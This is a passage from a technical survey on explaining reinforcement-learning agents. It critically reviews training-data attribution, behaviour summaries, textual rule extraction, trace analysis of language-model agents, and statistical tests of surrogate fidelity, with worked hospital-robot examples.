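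The reproduction's attributions for the two added games do not fit the rule in step 5. In Q*Bert, it attributes 93% of decisions to a cluster whose removal changed none of the agent's actions, although removing a different cluster changed all of them. In Breakout, it attributes every decision to a cluster whose removal changed no actions, although removing another cluster changed every action and altered the dataset least. Perhaps the columns describe different states, or the code applied the rule differently. The rule is also flawed because it always picks a cluster, even when no removal changes the action. In that case, all clusters tie at zero, and the rule picks the one whose removal alters the dataset least.

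For the second claim, Abdel Sadek and colleagues counted how many trajectories in a grid-world cluster shared a pattern, such as ending in lava, and found three clusters where more than 90% did. They also noticed that all the trajectories in a cluster had the same length, but this was no longer true when they increased the number of trajectories from 60 to 250. The clusters may therefore partly reflect length rather than behaviour when there are few trajectories. In Seaquest, only one of the three behaviours named in the original paper, refilling oxygen, clearly matched a cluster.

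The grid-world results supported the third claim. On a larger grid with 300 trajectories, most decisions were attributed to trajectories that were, on average, more than six steps away. Some distant influence is expected, since an agent learns the value of a cell from what happens further along the route. But the measure probably exaggerates this influence, because the method credits a whole cluster and so counts a distant trajectory even if only other trajectories in its cluster mattered. For the decision to go right from cell (1, 1), the policy trained without the cluster rated all four directions equally, so the deleted trajectories had supplied the agent's only basis for preferring any direction.

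In a repeat of the human study with 20 people, about 72.5% picked an attributed trajectory as the best explanation from four options, two of which were attributed. Abdel Sadek and colleagues considered the sample too small to confirm the claim. The results also cover only two states, which is a more serious limit than the number of people. Overall, the researchers judge the method to be "of questionable effect" because it does not yet carry over to many environments.

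### Shorter pieces of behaviour

A training episode, such as one delivery, can include careful driving, a slip and a recovery, so attributing a decision to the whole episode reveals little about which part mattered. *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Rishav, Nath and colleagues, 2025) splits trajectories into behaviours before attributing decisions to them. A neural network compresses each short sequence of states and actions into one of a limited set of codes, 16 for a small grid and 128 for harder tasks. The method then links the codes in a graph, based on how often one follows another and how similar they are, and divides the graph into groups. Each group is a behaviour, such as "crossing lava" or "approaching the goal".

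The method fits a separate behaviour-cloning model to each behaviour and attributes an action to the behaviour whose model's prediction is closest to what the policy did. For discrete actions, it compares probabilities. If the robot chooses "slow" with probability 0.9, and the models for "approaching a wet floor" and "leaving the lift" give "slow" probabilities of 0.85 and 0.4, the method attributes the action to approaching a wet floor.

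This method takes less compute than retraining the policy, but because it doesn't delete any data, it shows which recorded behaviour the action resembles rather than which episodes caused it. A robot might slow down near wet floors because of slips in another part of the log, and the method would still point to the segments near wet floors. It would also be hard to separate two behaviours that both call for "slow".

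Rishav and colleagues report that attribution was highly accurate, but they give no figure and do not say what would count as a correct attribution. They chose the balance between the two kinds of link partly to make the groups interpretable. Even so, three of the ten Seaquest groups have the label "exploration variety", which would not help someone asking about a particular decision.

Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *TREX*, keep the deletion test but apply it to segments of 20 steps. They study agents with two goals, such as running fast and saving energy. They argue that if deleting a cluster raises one return and lowers the other, this is better evidence that the cluster matters to the trade-off than a fall in both, which may only mean that the new policy had poorer data. For single-goal agents too, a general decline in performance is weak evidence about any particular decision.

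However, the segments in *TREX* come from running the finished agent in a simulator, and the retrained policies are smaller models that imitate it. The results therefore show what the imitators learned from the agent's behaviour, but not which training data led to the agent's own decisions.

### When the policy makes its own data

The deletion test is harder to define for an agent that learns online, because each record changes the policy and therefore which records the agent collects next. If a robot had not slipped in delivery 2, it might have driven faster in delivery 3 and slipped there.

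Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, avoid this problem by explaining one round of training at a time. They study proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm that collects a batch of experience, updates the policy on it several times, and then discards it. Within a round the batch is fixed. For each record $z_i$, they compute

$$I_i = \sum_j \nabla f(\theta_j)\cdot\nabla L(\theta_j, z_i),$$

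where $\theta_j$ are the policy's weights at update $j$, $L$ is the objective that training increases, and $f$ is the behaviour to explain. The sum runs over the updates that used the record. The first gradient is the direction in which the weights would have to move to strengthen the behaviour, and the second is the direction in which the record pushes them.

Suppose a network has just two weights and the first direction is $(1, -2)$. Each record can be scored without retraining the network. A record that pushes the weights by $(0.5, -1)$ scores $0.5 + 2 = 2.5$, so it strengthened the behaviour, while one that pushes them by $(1, 1)$ scores $1 - 2 = -1$, so it weakened the behaviour.

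Hu and colleagues use two choices of $f$. The first, $\log \pi(a \mid s)$, is for explaining a single action. The second is a proxy for the return, and rises when the policy favours actions with a positive *advantage*, meaning actions that do better than the policy's average in that state. On a small maze of ice and holes, they checked the algorithm's advantage estimates against averages over many simulated runs. The records that harmed learning most tended to have very inaccurate estimates, often with the wrong sign, so the agent was learning from bad moves that it had rated as good.

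They also tracked how a simulated car learned to slow down behind another vehicle. Early in training, any record in which slowing down had seemed to help strengthened this behavior, whatever the traffic. Later, the most influential records came from similar situations, with a car close ahead. Near the end, the influence scores were mostly noise. The explanation for the same action can therefore differ between training rounds, and the last round, which produced the finished policy, may be the least informative.

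A record's score for one round can also misrepresent its long-run effect. In *RL-IF*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) found records in a moon-landing game that looked harmful within their own round but stabilised the lander and helped in the end. Their method tracks a record's effect through later rounds, both in the updates to the weights and in the data that the changed policy collects.

They compared its scores with the real thing, which the earlier gradient work mostly could not. They deleted subsets of the data, trained again with fresh experience, and computed the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects:

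| Method | Ant (a four-legged robot) | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.03 | −0.06 |
| TracIn, the basis of Hu and colleagues' score | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| RL-IF, weight updates only | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| RL-IF, both routes | 0.19 | 0.22 |

RL-IF is clearly better than TracIn, but a correlation of 0.2 is weak. Part of the shortfall may come from noise in the retraining, which no method could predict. The test also covered only two consecutive rounds. Liu and colleagues show that discarding records with bad scores makes training more efficient. Weak scores can be good enough for that because errors average out over thousands of records, but they can't reliably show that a particular record caused a particular decision.

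### Training half a network on each experience

Many agents keep old experience in a buffer and learn from it repeatedly, so a single record can have an effect for as long as it stays there. In *Which Experiences Are Influential for RL Agents?*, Hiraoka, Wang and colleagues (2024) prepare for the deletion test during training. They give each experience a random mask that switches off about half of the network's parameters whenever the network learns from that experience, so the switched-off parameters never train on it directly. To estimate how the agent would behave without the experience, they flip the mask and run the network with only those parameters.

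In the buffers Hiraoka and colleagues consider, $I$ training steps produce about $I$ experiences, so retraining once for each experience would take about $I^2$ steps. For a simulated humanoid, the masked method took about one day in total, compared with an estimated 462 days for retraining. They give the same mask to each group of 5,000 experiences, so both figures are for groups. Retraining for each experience separately would take 5,000 times as long, which is more than 6,000 years. Despite the paper's title, the published results are therefore about groups of experiences.

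The accuracy test compared how well the two halves of each network fitted an experience that only one half had learned from. That half fitted it better in over 90% of cases for the network that estimates values, and in over 70% to over 90% for the policy, depending on the task. This weak test confirms that the mask mostly keeps an experience out of the other half, but not that the method correctly predicts how a retrained agent would act. The proof behind the method assumes that other experiences have negligible influence on each masked half, but the halves overlap, and parameters trained on one experience help set the targets from which others are learned.

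The method can also repair an agent. In the two worst of ten runs on a hopping robot, switching off the most harmful block raised the return from about 1,000 to over 3,000. Some of the harmful experiences involved stumbling or falling. But finding the block required running the agent in a simulator with each mask flipped in turn. An inspector also can't apply the method to an existing policy, because the masks must be present from the start of training.

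### Replaying the log exactly

Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026), in *D'BEAST*, eliminate retraining noise by studying an agent simple enough that its training can be recomputed. The agent drives a simulated car and stores its values in a table, with one entry for each combination of situation and action. Its training log records every update in order, including the step size $\alpha$, which sets how far the entry moves towards its new target. Repeating the updates from the same initial table produces exactly the same final table.

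Irfan and colleagues call an update a bad experience if a safety or task event occurred in it, such as leaving the road, hitting a pedestrian or touching the edge of the lane. They replay the log under three conditions. FULL repeats every update. SKIP leaves out the bad experiences. NEUTRALIZE keeps them but removes the event's penalty from the reward.

A small version of the hospital robot example illustrates the difference between the last two. Suppose the robot has crossed damp floors fast three times and slipped the third time. A slip ends the delivery. If the robot doesn't slip, the rest of the delivery is worth 3 points, so a safe fast crossing is worth $2 + 3 = 5$ and a slow one $1 + 3 = 4$. After the two safe crossings, the table entry for "fast" is 5. The step size in *D'BEAST* is $n^{-0.6}$ for the $n$-th update of an entry, or 0.52 for the third.

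| Replay | Target of the third update | Final value of "fast" | Value of "slow" | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FULL | −20 | −7.9 | 4 | slow |
| SKIP | no update | 5 | 4 | fast |
| NEUTRALIZE | 2 | 3.4 | 4 | slow |

The robot would drive fast here if it had not slipped during training. If the slip had happened but carried no penalty, the robot would still drive slowly, because the slip cut the delivery short. Its caution therefore depends on the slip itself rather than the penalty.

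The car learned in six stages, from a straight road to a 232-metre loop with four junctions, a parked vehicle and a pedestrian. Irfan and colleagues tested each version from 40 new starting positions and counted how often it reached the goal:

| Stage | FULL | SKIP | NEUTRALIZE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Turn | 38 | 40 | 40 |
| Loop | 40 | 27 | 9 |
| Parked vehicle | 38 | 39 | 38 |
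| Pedestrian | 34 | 32 | 10 |
| Full task | 33 | 0 | 0 |

In three stages the bad experiences made almost no difference. In the loop and pedestrian stages, keeping them without penalties was worse than leaving them out, probably because the agent still collected the ordinary reward for progress on its way off the road and so came to prefer the action. For the full task, only the last 1,200 training episodes could be edited, and bad experiences made up 22% of their updates. Irfan and colleagues did not try removing the same number of ordinary updates, so some of the collapse from 33 to 0 may come from deleting a fifth of the data. That would not explain the result for NEUTRALIZE, which deletes nothing.

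To explain single decisions, they looked at the last ten choices before SKIP or NEUTRALIZE failed and picked the latest one where FULL would have acted differently, which gave 47 distinct decisions. For each, they searched for the smallest group of bad experiences that would change FULL's choice if the experiences, or their penalties, were removed. They found one every time, and in 46 cases the agent then chose the same action as the failing policy. A single experience was enough for 25 of the decisions.

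In one example, the car steers left and brakes before a junction instead of driving straight on with the throttle open. The explanation is "episode 435, straight + throttle, road departure". FULL values steering left and braking 6.14 points above driving straight. Removing that experience puts driving straight ahead by 1.49. Keeping the experience but removing its penalty leaves steering left and braking ahead by 0.48. The penalty therefore accounts for 5.66 of the 7.63 points by which episode 435 shifted the comparison, and the rest comes from the end of the episode and its other rewards. A developer can look up the episode and judge whether the lesson was sensible.

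Irfan and colleagues also removed the same number of other bad experiences at random, the kind of control that the cluster method lacked. This never changed the choice, which is unsurprising for a table because most entries have nothing to do with the decision. A more informative control removed ordinary experiences of the rejected action in the same state, and this changed the choice in 6 of the 26 cases where such experiences existed. Some decisions therefore also depended on ordinary experiences.

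In a final test, a failing policy drove the car until the explained decision, and then FULL took over. FULL reached the goal in three of nine valid runs, and in none when its table lacked the explaining experiences. In the other six runs, FULL took over too late to save the car. The three successes suggest that these experiences can affect the outcome of a drive as well as a single choice, but nine runs are very few.

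The explained decisions are also unusual. They lie on the path of a failing policy, and FULL itself passed through the state in only 38 of the 140 cases from which the 47 came. Many choices were close. On the full task, the median gap between the two best actions was 0.009 points, so a small edit could reverse their ranking. In five of the 47 cases, the agent had never tried the action it preferred, and that action's value was left over from the initial table. Each stage was trained only once, so another training run might have produced different explanations.

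Exact replay depends on storing the values in a table. Seven coarse features describe the car's situation, and each update changes one entry. In a neural network, one update shifts the values of many situations, and replaying millions of updates for every candidate group would take as much computation as retraining. Irfan and colleagues suggest using the tabular results as a reference for checking approximate methods, which would be a better test than most of those methods have had so far.

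Even for a table, replaying the log without one episode leaves the other episodes unchanged. If the car had not left the road in episode 435, it would have driven differently in episode 436, and might have left the road there instead. Liu and colleagues found that accounting for such changes in later data added almost nothing to their predictions, but they looked at two rounds of training, not hundreds of episodes. Replay can show that the table would favour driving straight if episode 435 were removed from the recorded updates, but it can't show whether a car that had avoided that accident would now drive straight, because that depends on later episodes that never took place.

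## Summarising behaviour from execution traces

Attribution explains one decision at a time, but a supervisor who has to approve the robot for a new ward wants to know how it behaves in general. The recordings may cover ten thousand stretches of corridor, most of them dry and uneventful, so a person who watches from the beginning will probably give up before anything important happens.

### Choosing which moments to show

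Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, proposed showing people short clips of the moments when the agent's choice matters most. They define the importance of a state as the largest difference in value between any two of its actions:

$$I(s) = \max_{a,\,a'}\,\bigl[\,Q^\pi(s,a) - Q^\pi(s,a')\,\bigr].$$

It is the difference in value between the best action and the worst, which equals VIPER's weight whenever the policy picks its highest-valued action. The table gives this difference for four places on the robot's route, two of them new. The values leave out the rest of the delivery, which is assumed to add the same amount at either speed.

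| State | Chance of a slip, slow | Chance of a slip, fast | Value of "slow" | Value of "fast" | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry corridor | 0% | 0% | 1 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Wet corridor | 0% | 10% | 1 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| Wet ramp | 0% | 50% | 1 | −9 | 10.0 |
| Icy loading bay | 45% | 50% | −8.45 | −9 | 0.55 |

A summary with room for two clips would show the ramp and the wet corridor. It would leave out the loading bay, the most dangerous place on the route, because the robot slips there about half the time whichever action it takes. The measure finds choices with large consequences, so a supervisor who wants to see dangerous situations needs a different measure.

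Amir and Amir warn that the measure is sensitive to the number of possible actions. Suppose the robot could also reverse into a wall, which loses 50 points everywhere. The importance of the dry corridor would then be 52 and that of the ramp 51, so adding an action the robot never takes would move the dull corridor to the top of the list.

The original version of HIGHLIGHTS runs the agent in 50 simulated games and keeps the five most important states. For each one, it saves a 40-step clip, including ten steps after the important state. Amir and Amir say that the algorithm is easy to adapt to scan the states recorded in a log instead. The adapted version still needs $Q$-values, which are as hard to estimate from a log as they are for VIPER's weights.

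The five clips may all show much the same thing. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV therefore compares each new state with the most similar one in the summary, rather than with the least important one. If the summary holds a ramp with an importance of 10 and a dry corridor with an importance of 1, and the robot reaches a second ramp with an importance of 9, the plain algorithm replaces the corridor with the second ramp. The variant compares the two ramps, rejects the second because it is less important, and keeps the corridor.

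Amir and Amir tested the summaries by asking people to choose which of several Pacman-playing agents should play for them. Participants picked the better agent significantly more often after watching HIGHLIGHTS clips than after watching random clips or the start of the agent's games, and the variant improved their choices further. As *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out, studies of this kind mainly measure how well people judge an agent's proficiency. They don't show that viewers could predict what the agent would do next or explain why.

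Agents that differ only in ordinary situations are harder to compare. *I Don't Think So* (2021) notes that two agents are likely to share their most important states, so if they act alike in those, their summaries look alike even when one is much better overall. For example, two robots that both creep down wet ramps would produce nearly identical clips, even if one gets lost in dry corridors. *From Actions to Words* (2025) still used HIGHLIGHTS as the baseline for written summaries, and *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) used it as the baseline for a tool that lets people search for an agent's faults.

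### Ranking whole trajectories

A clip of 40 steps shows how an agent handles a moment but not how it carries out a whole task. Clifford F, Jay and colleagues (2025), in *Know your Trajectory*, rank complete trajectories instead. They multiply the importance of each state by a second factor and average over the trajectory:

$$I_\tau = \frac{1}{|\tau|}\sum_{(s,a)\in\tau} I(s)\,R(s,a).$$

They tried several choices of $R$ and preferred $|V(s)/V(s_{\text{final}})|$, which divides the value of the current state by that of the final state and is meant to measure closeness to the goal.

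The average can hide a critical moment. If we ignore the second factor, a delivery with one wet ramp and nine dry corridors scores $(10 + 9)/10 = 1.9$. With 99 dry corridors it scores 1.09, less than the 1.2 of a delivery entirely over ordinary wet floors.

Clifford F and colleagues collected trajectories throughout the training of two agents, so that the set included both good and bad attempts, and examined the five that each formula ranked highest. On LunarLander, the five chosen with the goal factor averaged a reward of 207 and took 319 steps, while the five chosen by importance alone averaged a reward of 117 and ran to the limit of 1,000 steps. On Acrobot, in which a two-jointed arm has to swing its tip up to a set height, the results differed little, at 68.8 steps against 70.0.

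The formula is doubtful on Acrobot. Each step gives a reward of −1, so values are negative, and more so further from the goal. Taking the absolute value therefore gives the most weight to the states furthest from the goal.

If the log includes rewards, sorting trajectories by total reward is a simpler way to find the successful ones. Clifford F and colleagues partly do this, picking the trajectory with the best outcome from among those ranked highest. A supervisor who sees only the best deliveries learns nothing about the ones that went wrong.

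For the second half of their explanation, after the ranking, they go through the chosen trajectory, replace the agent's action at each state in turn with a different one, and let the agent continue from there. Every resulting alternative to the trajectory chosen with the goal factor turned out worse, whereas some alternatives to the other method's choice turned out better. This explains well why the agent took one path and not another, but it requires a simulator. Clifford F and colleagues add that the method is less useful for a fully trained agent, because its trajectories are nearly all equally good.

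### From recorded states to sentences

Clips and rankings leave the viewer to put the pattern into words. Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, generate the words from the log and then measure how well they fit it. Someone might ask the robot's log, "When will you go fast?" The system answers in four steps:

1. A language model translates the question into a database query, which retrieves every recorded state in which the robot went fast.
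2. The system turns numbers into categories. It finds the thresholds by fitting a small decision tree to each feature, so a wetness of 0.08 becomes "low" and 0.71 becomes "high".
3. A clustering algorithm groups similar states. In each group, the system keeps the most frequent combinations of categories until they cover a set share of the group, such as 70%, and reports whatever those combinations have in common.
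4. A fixed template turns the result into a sentence, such as "I do this action when wetness is low and there is no sign."

The share in step 3 has a large effect on the text. Suppose that, of ten fast stretches in a group, seven were dry without a sign, two were dry with a sign, and one was wet without a sign. At 70%, the system keeps only the first combination and produces the sentence above. At 90%, it keeps the first two and reports only that wetness is low. At 100%, it keeps all three, which have nothing in common, so it produces no explanation.

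Terra and colleagues found the best fit to the data at 70%. Including everything lowered accuracy from 67% to 63%, and they conclude that the rare cases are most likely outliers. Some surely are, but in the example, the first case to drop out is the robot driving fast over an unmarked wet floor, which is the one a supervisor most needs to know about.

Using only the log, they score the text by converting it back into rules and comparing the rules' actions with the recorded ones. They also count how many recorded states no sentence covers and how many conditions appear under more than one action. Increasing the number of levels per feature from two to five lengthened the explanations from an average of 15 conditions to 20 and raised the share of actions they matched from 75% to 80%.

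In the final experiment, the rules controlled the agent. On the mountain car, rules with 92% accuracy sometimes got the car up the hill. On the cart-pole, rules that matched 73% of the recorded actions earned only 17% of the task's highest reward. This gap between accuracy and reward matters even to people who don't intend to replace the policy, because readers tend to take a sentence like "I go fast when it is dry" as a prediction.

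### Reasons that the data do not contain

Terra and colleagues chose not to have a language model write the answer. They tried three models, and all three left out some of the information and presented the rest with flaws.

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, use a language model to write the explanation. They first distil the policy into a decision tree. To explain a decision, they extract its path from root to leaf, turn it into text, and put it in the language model's prompt with a description of the task and a few examples. They describe the method as needing only observed states and actions, but they fit the tree with DAgger, so someone with only a log could fit the tree only once.

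Their main test is a simulated search and rescue task in which an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. The agents follow hand-written policies, so the researchers know the true reason for every move. Under the "rescue" policy, the engineer removes rubble as soon as it finds any, and under the "search" policy it explores every room first. Some moves, such as going east, fit both policies.

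A human expert checked GPT-4's explanations of 20 such ambiguous decisions for each policy. With the decision path in the prompt, the model named the right strategy 90% of the time for both policies. With recorded states and actions instead, it was right 60% of the time for "rescue" and never for "search". With neither, it was right 70% of the time for "rescue" and again never for "search". The most likely explanation is that, without the decision path, the model described what a rescue robot would normally do, which matched only the "rescue" policy.

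The path did not prevent all such guesses. When the "search" agents were pursuing a long-term goal, the model named the right strategy in 90% of cases but the right goal in only 25%. A path contains the conditions the tree checked, which Zhang and colleagues say can only suggest "possible intent".

For the robot, the path might be "wetness is above 0.5, so go slow". A language model could turn this into "The robot slows down on wet floors to protect patients from a collision." The first half restates the path, but the path contains nothing about patients or collisions. The robot may instead slow down because offline training penalised actions missing from its log, as described earlier, and the sentence would sound just as convincing. Zhang and colleagues found that laypeople struggle to spot invented facts in explanations. A safer design would print the tree's conditions beside the sentence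 and mark any statement of purpose as a guess unless the rewards or an experiment support it.

### Agents built on language models

Language-model agents can also need explaining. They work through tasks by calling tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. An agent's policy is the model together with the software around it, often called a *harness*, which provides the instructions and tools and controls how much of the history the model receives. The state is everything the model receives at each step, and the action is the text or tool call it returns. Changing one line of the instructions can change the policy even though the model's weights stay the same.

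*ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) deals with states and actions that are pieces of text, hardly any two of which are identical. It uses a language model to sort another agent's steps into categories, then fits a small state machine to the result. The case study is an agent that carries out security tests on 12 virtual machines, with 20 recorded runs on each. The model categorises the steps in three passes over the runs. It first proposes labels for the actions and the responses they produce, then merges labels that mean the same thing, and finally assigns each step one action label and one response label.

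An algorithm called Alergia then arranges the labelled runs in a tree, in which runs share a branch for as long as their labels agree. It merges two points with the same label if what follows them is similar enough. In the standard test, if a certain next step followed $f_1$ of $n_1$ visits to one point and $f_2$ of $n_2$ visits to the other, the two points can merge as long as

$$\left|\frac{f_1}{n_1} - \frac{f_2}{n_2}\right| < \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\tfrac{2}{\alpha}}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_1}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n_2}}\right),$$

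where $\alpha$ sets how readily the test separates them. The outcome is a Markov chain, a diagram of states with a probability on each arrow.

When records are short, this test can merge situations in which the agent behaves very differently. Suppose an agent that has just received an error tries again in nine of ten cases early in a run, but in only one of ten late in a run. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the right-hand side is 0.86, which is larger than the difference of 0.8, so the algorithm would merge the two situations into a single "error" state with a 50% chance of a retry. With 100 visits to each situation and the same retry rates, the right-hand side falls to 0.27 and the algorithm would keep them separate. Twenty runs of at most 20 steps provide at most 400 steps, so one of the learned chains, which has 57 states, averages at most about seven visits per state. Its probabilities are therefore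 rough, and the algorithm may have merged situations in which the agent behaves differently.

The chains still show patterns that are hard to see in a single run. On one machine, once the agent had found what it needed, it completed the task immediately in 30% of cases and kept exploring in the other 70%. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues say they do not know exactly why it kept exploring.

To make the chain easier to read, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues keep only the paths that lead to success and remove loops. This reduced the 57 states to seven, but it also removes the failures. A second method merges groups of states that lead back to one another, and on one machine it absorbed a step that was important to the agent's success. The researchers have not yet tested whether people understand the diagrams. They used the diagrams to guide a smaller language model one step at a time, which raised its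 successes from 1 to 23 in 60 attempts. The chains therefore contain useful information about the tasks, but a different test would be needed to show that they accurately describe the original agent's policy.

### Comparing 80 models

A trace of one agent cannot show whether a habit comes from the model, the harness or the task. To separate the three, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) collected 345,667 published trajectories in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*. They removed unsuitable records, limited how many came from any one combination, and analysed the remaining 27,803, which cover 80 models, 50 harnesses and 12 kinds of task.

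They described each trajectory by 318 features. Of these, 211 concern actions, such as how often the agent states a plan or what it does after an error, and rely on a language model that labelled every step. The other 107 are mostly word counts. For each feature $y$ of a trajectory $i$, they fitted

$$y_i = \mu + \alpha_{\text{task}} + \beta_{\text{harness}} + \gamma_{\text{model}} + e_i$$

and subtracted the estimated effects of the task and the harness.

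Suppose model A plans in 50% of its steps with harness X, and model B plans in 50% of its steps with harness Y. The two models look equally likely to plan. But on the same tasks, model C plans in 40% of its steps with X and 60% with Y. Harness Y therefore seems to add 20 percentage points, so we would expect B to plan in only 30% of its steps with X. This calculation needs models like C that have run with both harnesses, and it assumes that Y adds the same amount for every model. If Y's instructions affect B more than C, the formula attributes the difference to B's own tendency to plan or to noise.

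Zhao and colleagues then kept only the features that gave similar results when they split a model's runs on a task into random halves, which left 179. Of these, 118 ranked models similarly across tasks, and 79 of those also differed enough between models. They condensed the 79 into six factors, which they named planful, deliberate, talkative, responsible, energetic and absolutist. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 4.8 were the most planful, and GPT-5.1 was the least.

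Some of these names overstate what the data show. A model scores high on "responsible" if it uses words like "we", "you", "please" and "thanks", whether or not it acts responsibly. The third test requires only that differences between models account for 10% of the variation left in a feature, so for some features up to 90% of that variation may be among runs of the same model. The factors describe averages over many runs and are a poor guide to any single run.

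Models that planned more succeeded at more tasks, with a correlation of 0.38. Zhao and colleagues conclude that planning directly helps models succeed, but newer models also plan more, and they may succeed more often for other reasons. The measure of success was also a raw average, unadjusted for the difficulty of each model's tasks.

The factors correlated only weakly with the models' answers to a standard human personality questionnaire. The correlations averaged 0.11 in absolute value, and none was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. An agent's description of its own habits is therefore a poor substitute for its log.

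### Rules from the records of two auditors

A language model that can describe an agent from its traces might also be able to write down the rules that human experts follow. In *Trace2Policy*, Zha, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this at a large Chinese logistics carrier, where auditors approve or reject appeals about who is liable for damaged parcels. Software recorded two auditors' clicks, typing and screens over 555 cases. One AI model turned 476 of these cases into structured records, and another used the records to write 62 rules.

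Giving the rules to five language models as instructions did not improve their average accuracy on 111 test cases, which was 69.2% with the rules and 70.3% without them. On 139 other cases, the rules made two strong models less accurate. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 82.7% to 74.1% and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 84.2% to 77.0%, apparently because they followed the rules even in cases they would have decided correctly without them. A weaker model improved by 22.8 points.

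Zha and colleagues then refined the rules over eight rounds. In each round they ran the rules on some cases, sorted the errors by whether a rule was missing, wrong or in conflict with another, and fixed the rules accordingly. Average accuracy on the 111 cases rose to 78.9%, but they had used those same cases to refine the rules.

The errors show that the first version had not accounted for changes to the liability code. The auditors' system displays a parcel's current code, which an auditor may have changed during the review that the record describes. A rule that relied on the code was therefore using part of the decision to predict the decision. In the fifth round, this reduced accuracy from 90% to 70% on a small batch of cases. The hospital robot would have the same problem if it put out the warning signs itself after slowing down. The rule "slow if there is a sign" would fit its log perfectly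 but could not predict when the robot would slow down on a new floor.

The auditors also began a comment with "C:" to show that they were reassigning liability, which meant they had approved the appeal. No manual mentioned this. In other cases, head office acted on an appeal without granting what the customer had asked for. The records contained the marks and the actions but not what they meant to the auditors, so a language model summarising the records had no sound basis for the rule.

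The carrier eventually ran the rules as 1,193 lines of Python code, with no language model making decisions. The table compares its accuracy with that of approving every appeal, and with Claude Opus 4.6 where Zha and colleagues tested it:

| Cases | Approve everything | Opus, no rules | Opus with refined rules | Python code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 993 used in development | 74.6% | 43.8% | 69.8% | 79.6% |
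| 1,462 held out | 76.6% | – | – | 77.3% |
| 894 from a later week | 74.6% | – | – | 76.8% |
| 139 held out, from the earlier experiments | 77.0% | 82.7% | 77.2% | 74.1% |

On the development cases, the code is almost ten points more accurate than the refined rules in a prompt. Some of that gain may come from consistency, since code can't skip a rule. But the engineers also extended the code by hand during 22 days of use, and Zha and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of compiling the rules from that of the manual work. On the 1,462 held-out cases, the code beats approving everything by 0.7 points, well within the margin of error. The code is still more useful because it catches some of the appeals that ought to fail, though only 28% to 39% of them across the four sets.

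Even these scores may be too high. Once the system was in use, the auditors saw its recommendation before making the decision that was then treated as the correct answer. Zha and colleagues warn that seeing the recommendation could have made the auditors more likely to agree with it, and propose a study in which auditors decide without seeing it.

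## Testing an explanation without running the policy

A hospital with a readable surrogate for its robot's controller may want to know whether the surrogate matches the controller, whether it would drive the robot well, and whether it helps staff predict what the robot will do. Each question needs its own test, because a surrogate that passes one test can fail the others. The hospital can do much of this testing before the surrogate controls anything.

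### Agreement on cases held back

An explainer should measure fidelity on records that were not used to fit the surrogate. Choosing individual rows at random makes the test too easy, because neighbouring stretches of a delivery are similar and near-copies of the fitted rows end up in the test set. The explainer should instead hold back whole deliveries that resemble the intended use. If the hospital will use the tree next year, the explainer can fit it to records from January to September and test it on those from October to December, when the floors are wetter and the vendor may have updated the software. If a second hospital wants the tree, a better test uses a site left out of the fitting. Holding back a group of users, such as those on the children's ward, shows whether the tree still works for people who behave differently around the robot.

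Suppose the surrogate agrees with the teacher on every held-out case. Its true error rate $p$ may still be above zero. If the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no error in $n$ of them is $(1-p)^n$, and setting this to 5% gives

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

By the *rule of three*, if 3,000 cases contain no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 in 1,000. A single failure would raise the bound to about 1.6 in 1,000.

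The bound holds only for cases like those in the test. Here are 3,000 invented ones, sorted by region of the state space:

| Stretch | Held-out cases | Disagreements | Upper bound on error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, no sign | 2,600 | 0 | 0.12% |
| Wet, sign | 340 | 0 | 0.9% |
| Wet, no sign | 60 | 0 | 5% |
| Dry, sign | 0 | – | 100% |
| All | 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

A vendor could truthfully advertise the last row, but a supervisor worried about unmarked wet floors needs the third row. The density-ratio bound described earlier would combine these differences into one number for a new building, but the table also shows where more data would help.

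The rule also requires independent cases. If the 3,000 stretches come from 150 deliveries, and a dirty sensor spoils a whole delivery at a time, the hospital has only 150 independent cases, and the bound is 2% of deliveries. The rule doesn't apply if an explainer finds an error, repairs the tree and tests it again on the same cases, because the repair used those cases.

The surrogate tree can abstain where data are sparse. A leaf with five held-out cases and no errors could still be wrong 45% of the time, and lowering that bound to 5% takes about 60 cases without errors. The tree could therefore print "too few cases" in any leaf with fewer than 60. Counting cases per leaf isn't quite enough, since a floor with a wetness of 0.95 may fall in a leaf with plenty of cases, all with a wetness between 0.3 and 0.8. The tree can also abstain when the nearest recorded state is too far away. Any report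 of the tree's fidelity should include how often it abstains, because a tree that answers only on dry floors will score close to 100%.

### Reweighting old deliveries

To estimate how well the surrogate would drive, an engineer can look for old deliveries in which the robot happened to do what the surrogate would have done. *Importance sampling* makes this idea exact. Let $\pi$ be the policy to evaluate and $G(\tau)$ the return of trajectory $\tau$. The value of $\pi$ is

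$$v^\pi = \sum_\tau p_\pi(\tau)\,G(\tau) = \sum_\tau p_{\pi_\beta}(\tau)\,\frac{p_\pi(\tau)}{p_{\pi_\beta}(\tau)}\,G(\tau).$$

The second sum is an average over trajectories of the behaviour policy, which are the ones in the log. The starting distribution and the environment's transitions are the same for both policies, so they cancel, leaving

$$w(\tau) = \prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t)}, \qquad \hat v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w(\tau_i)\,G(\tau_i).$$

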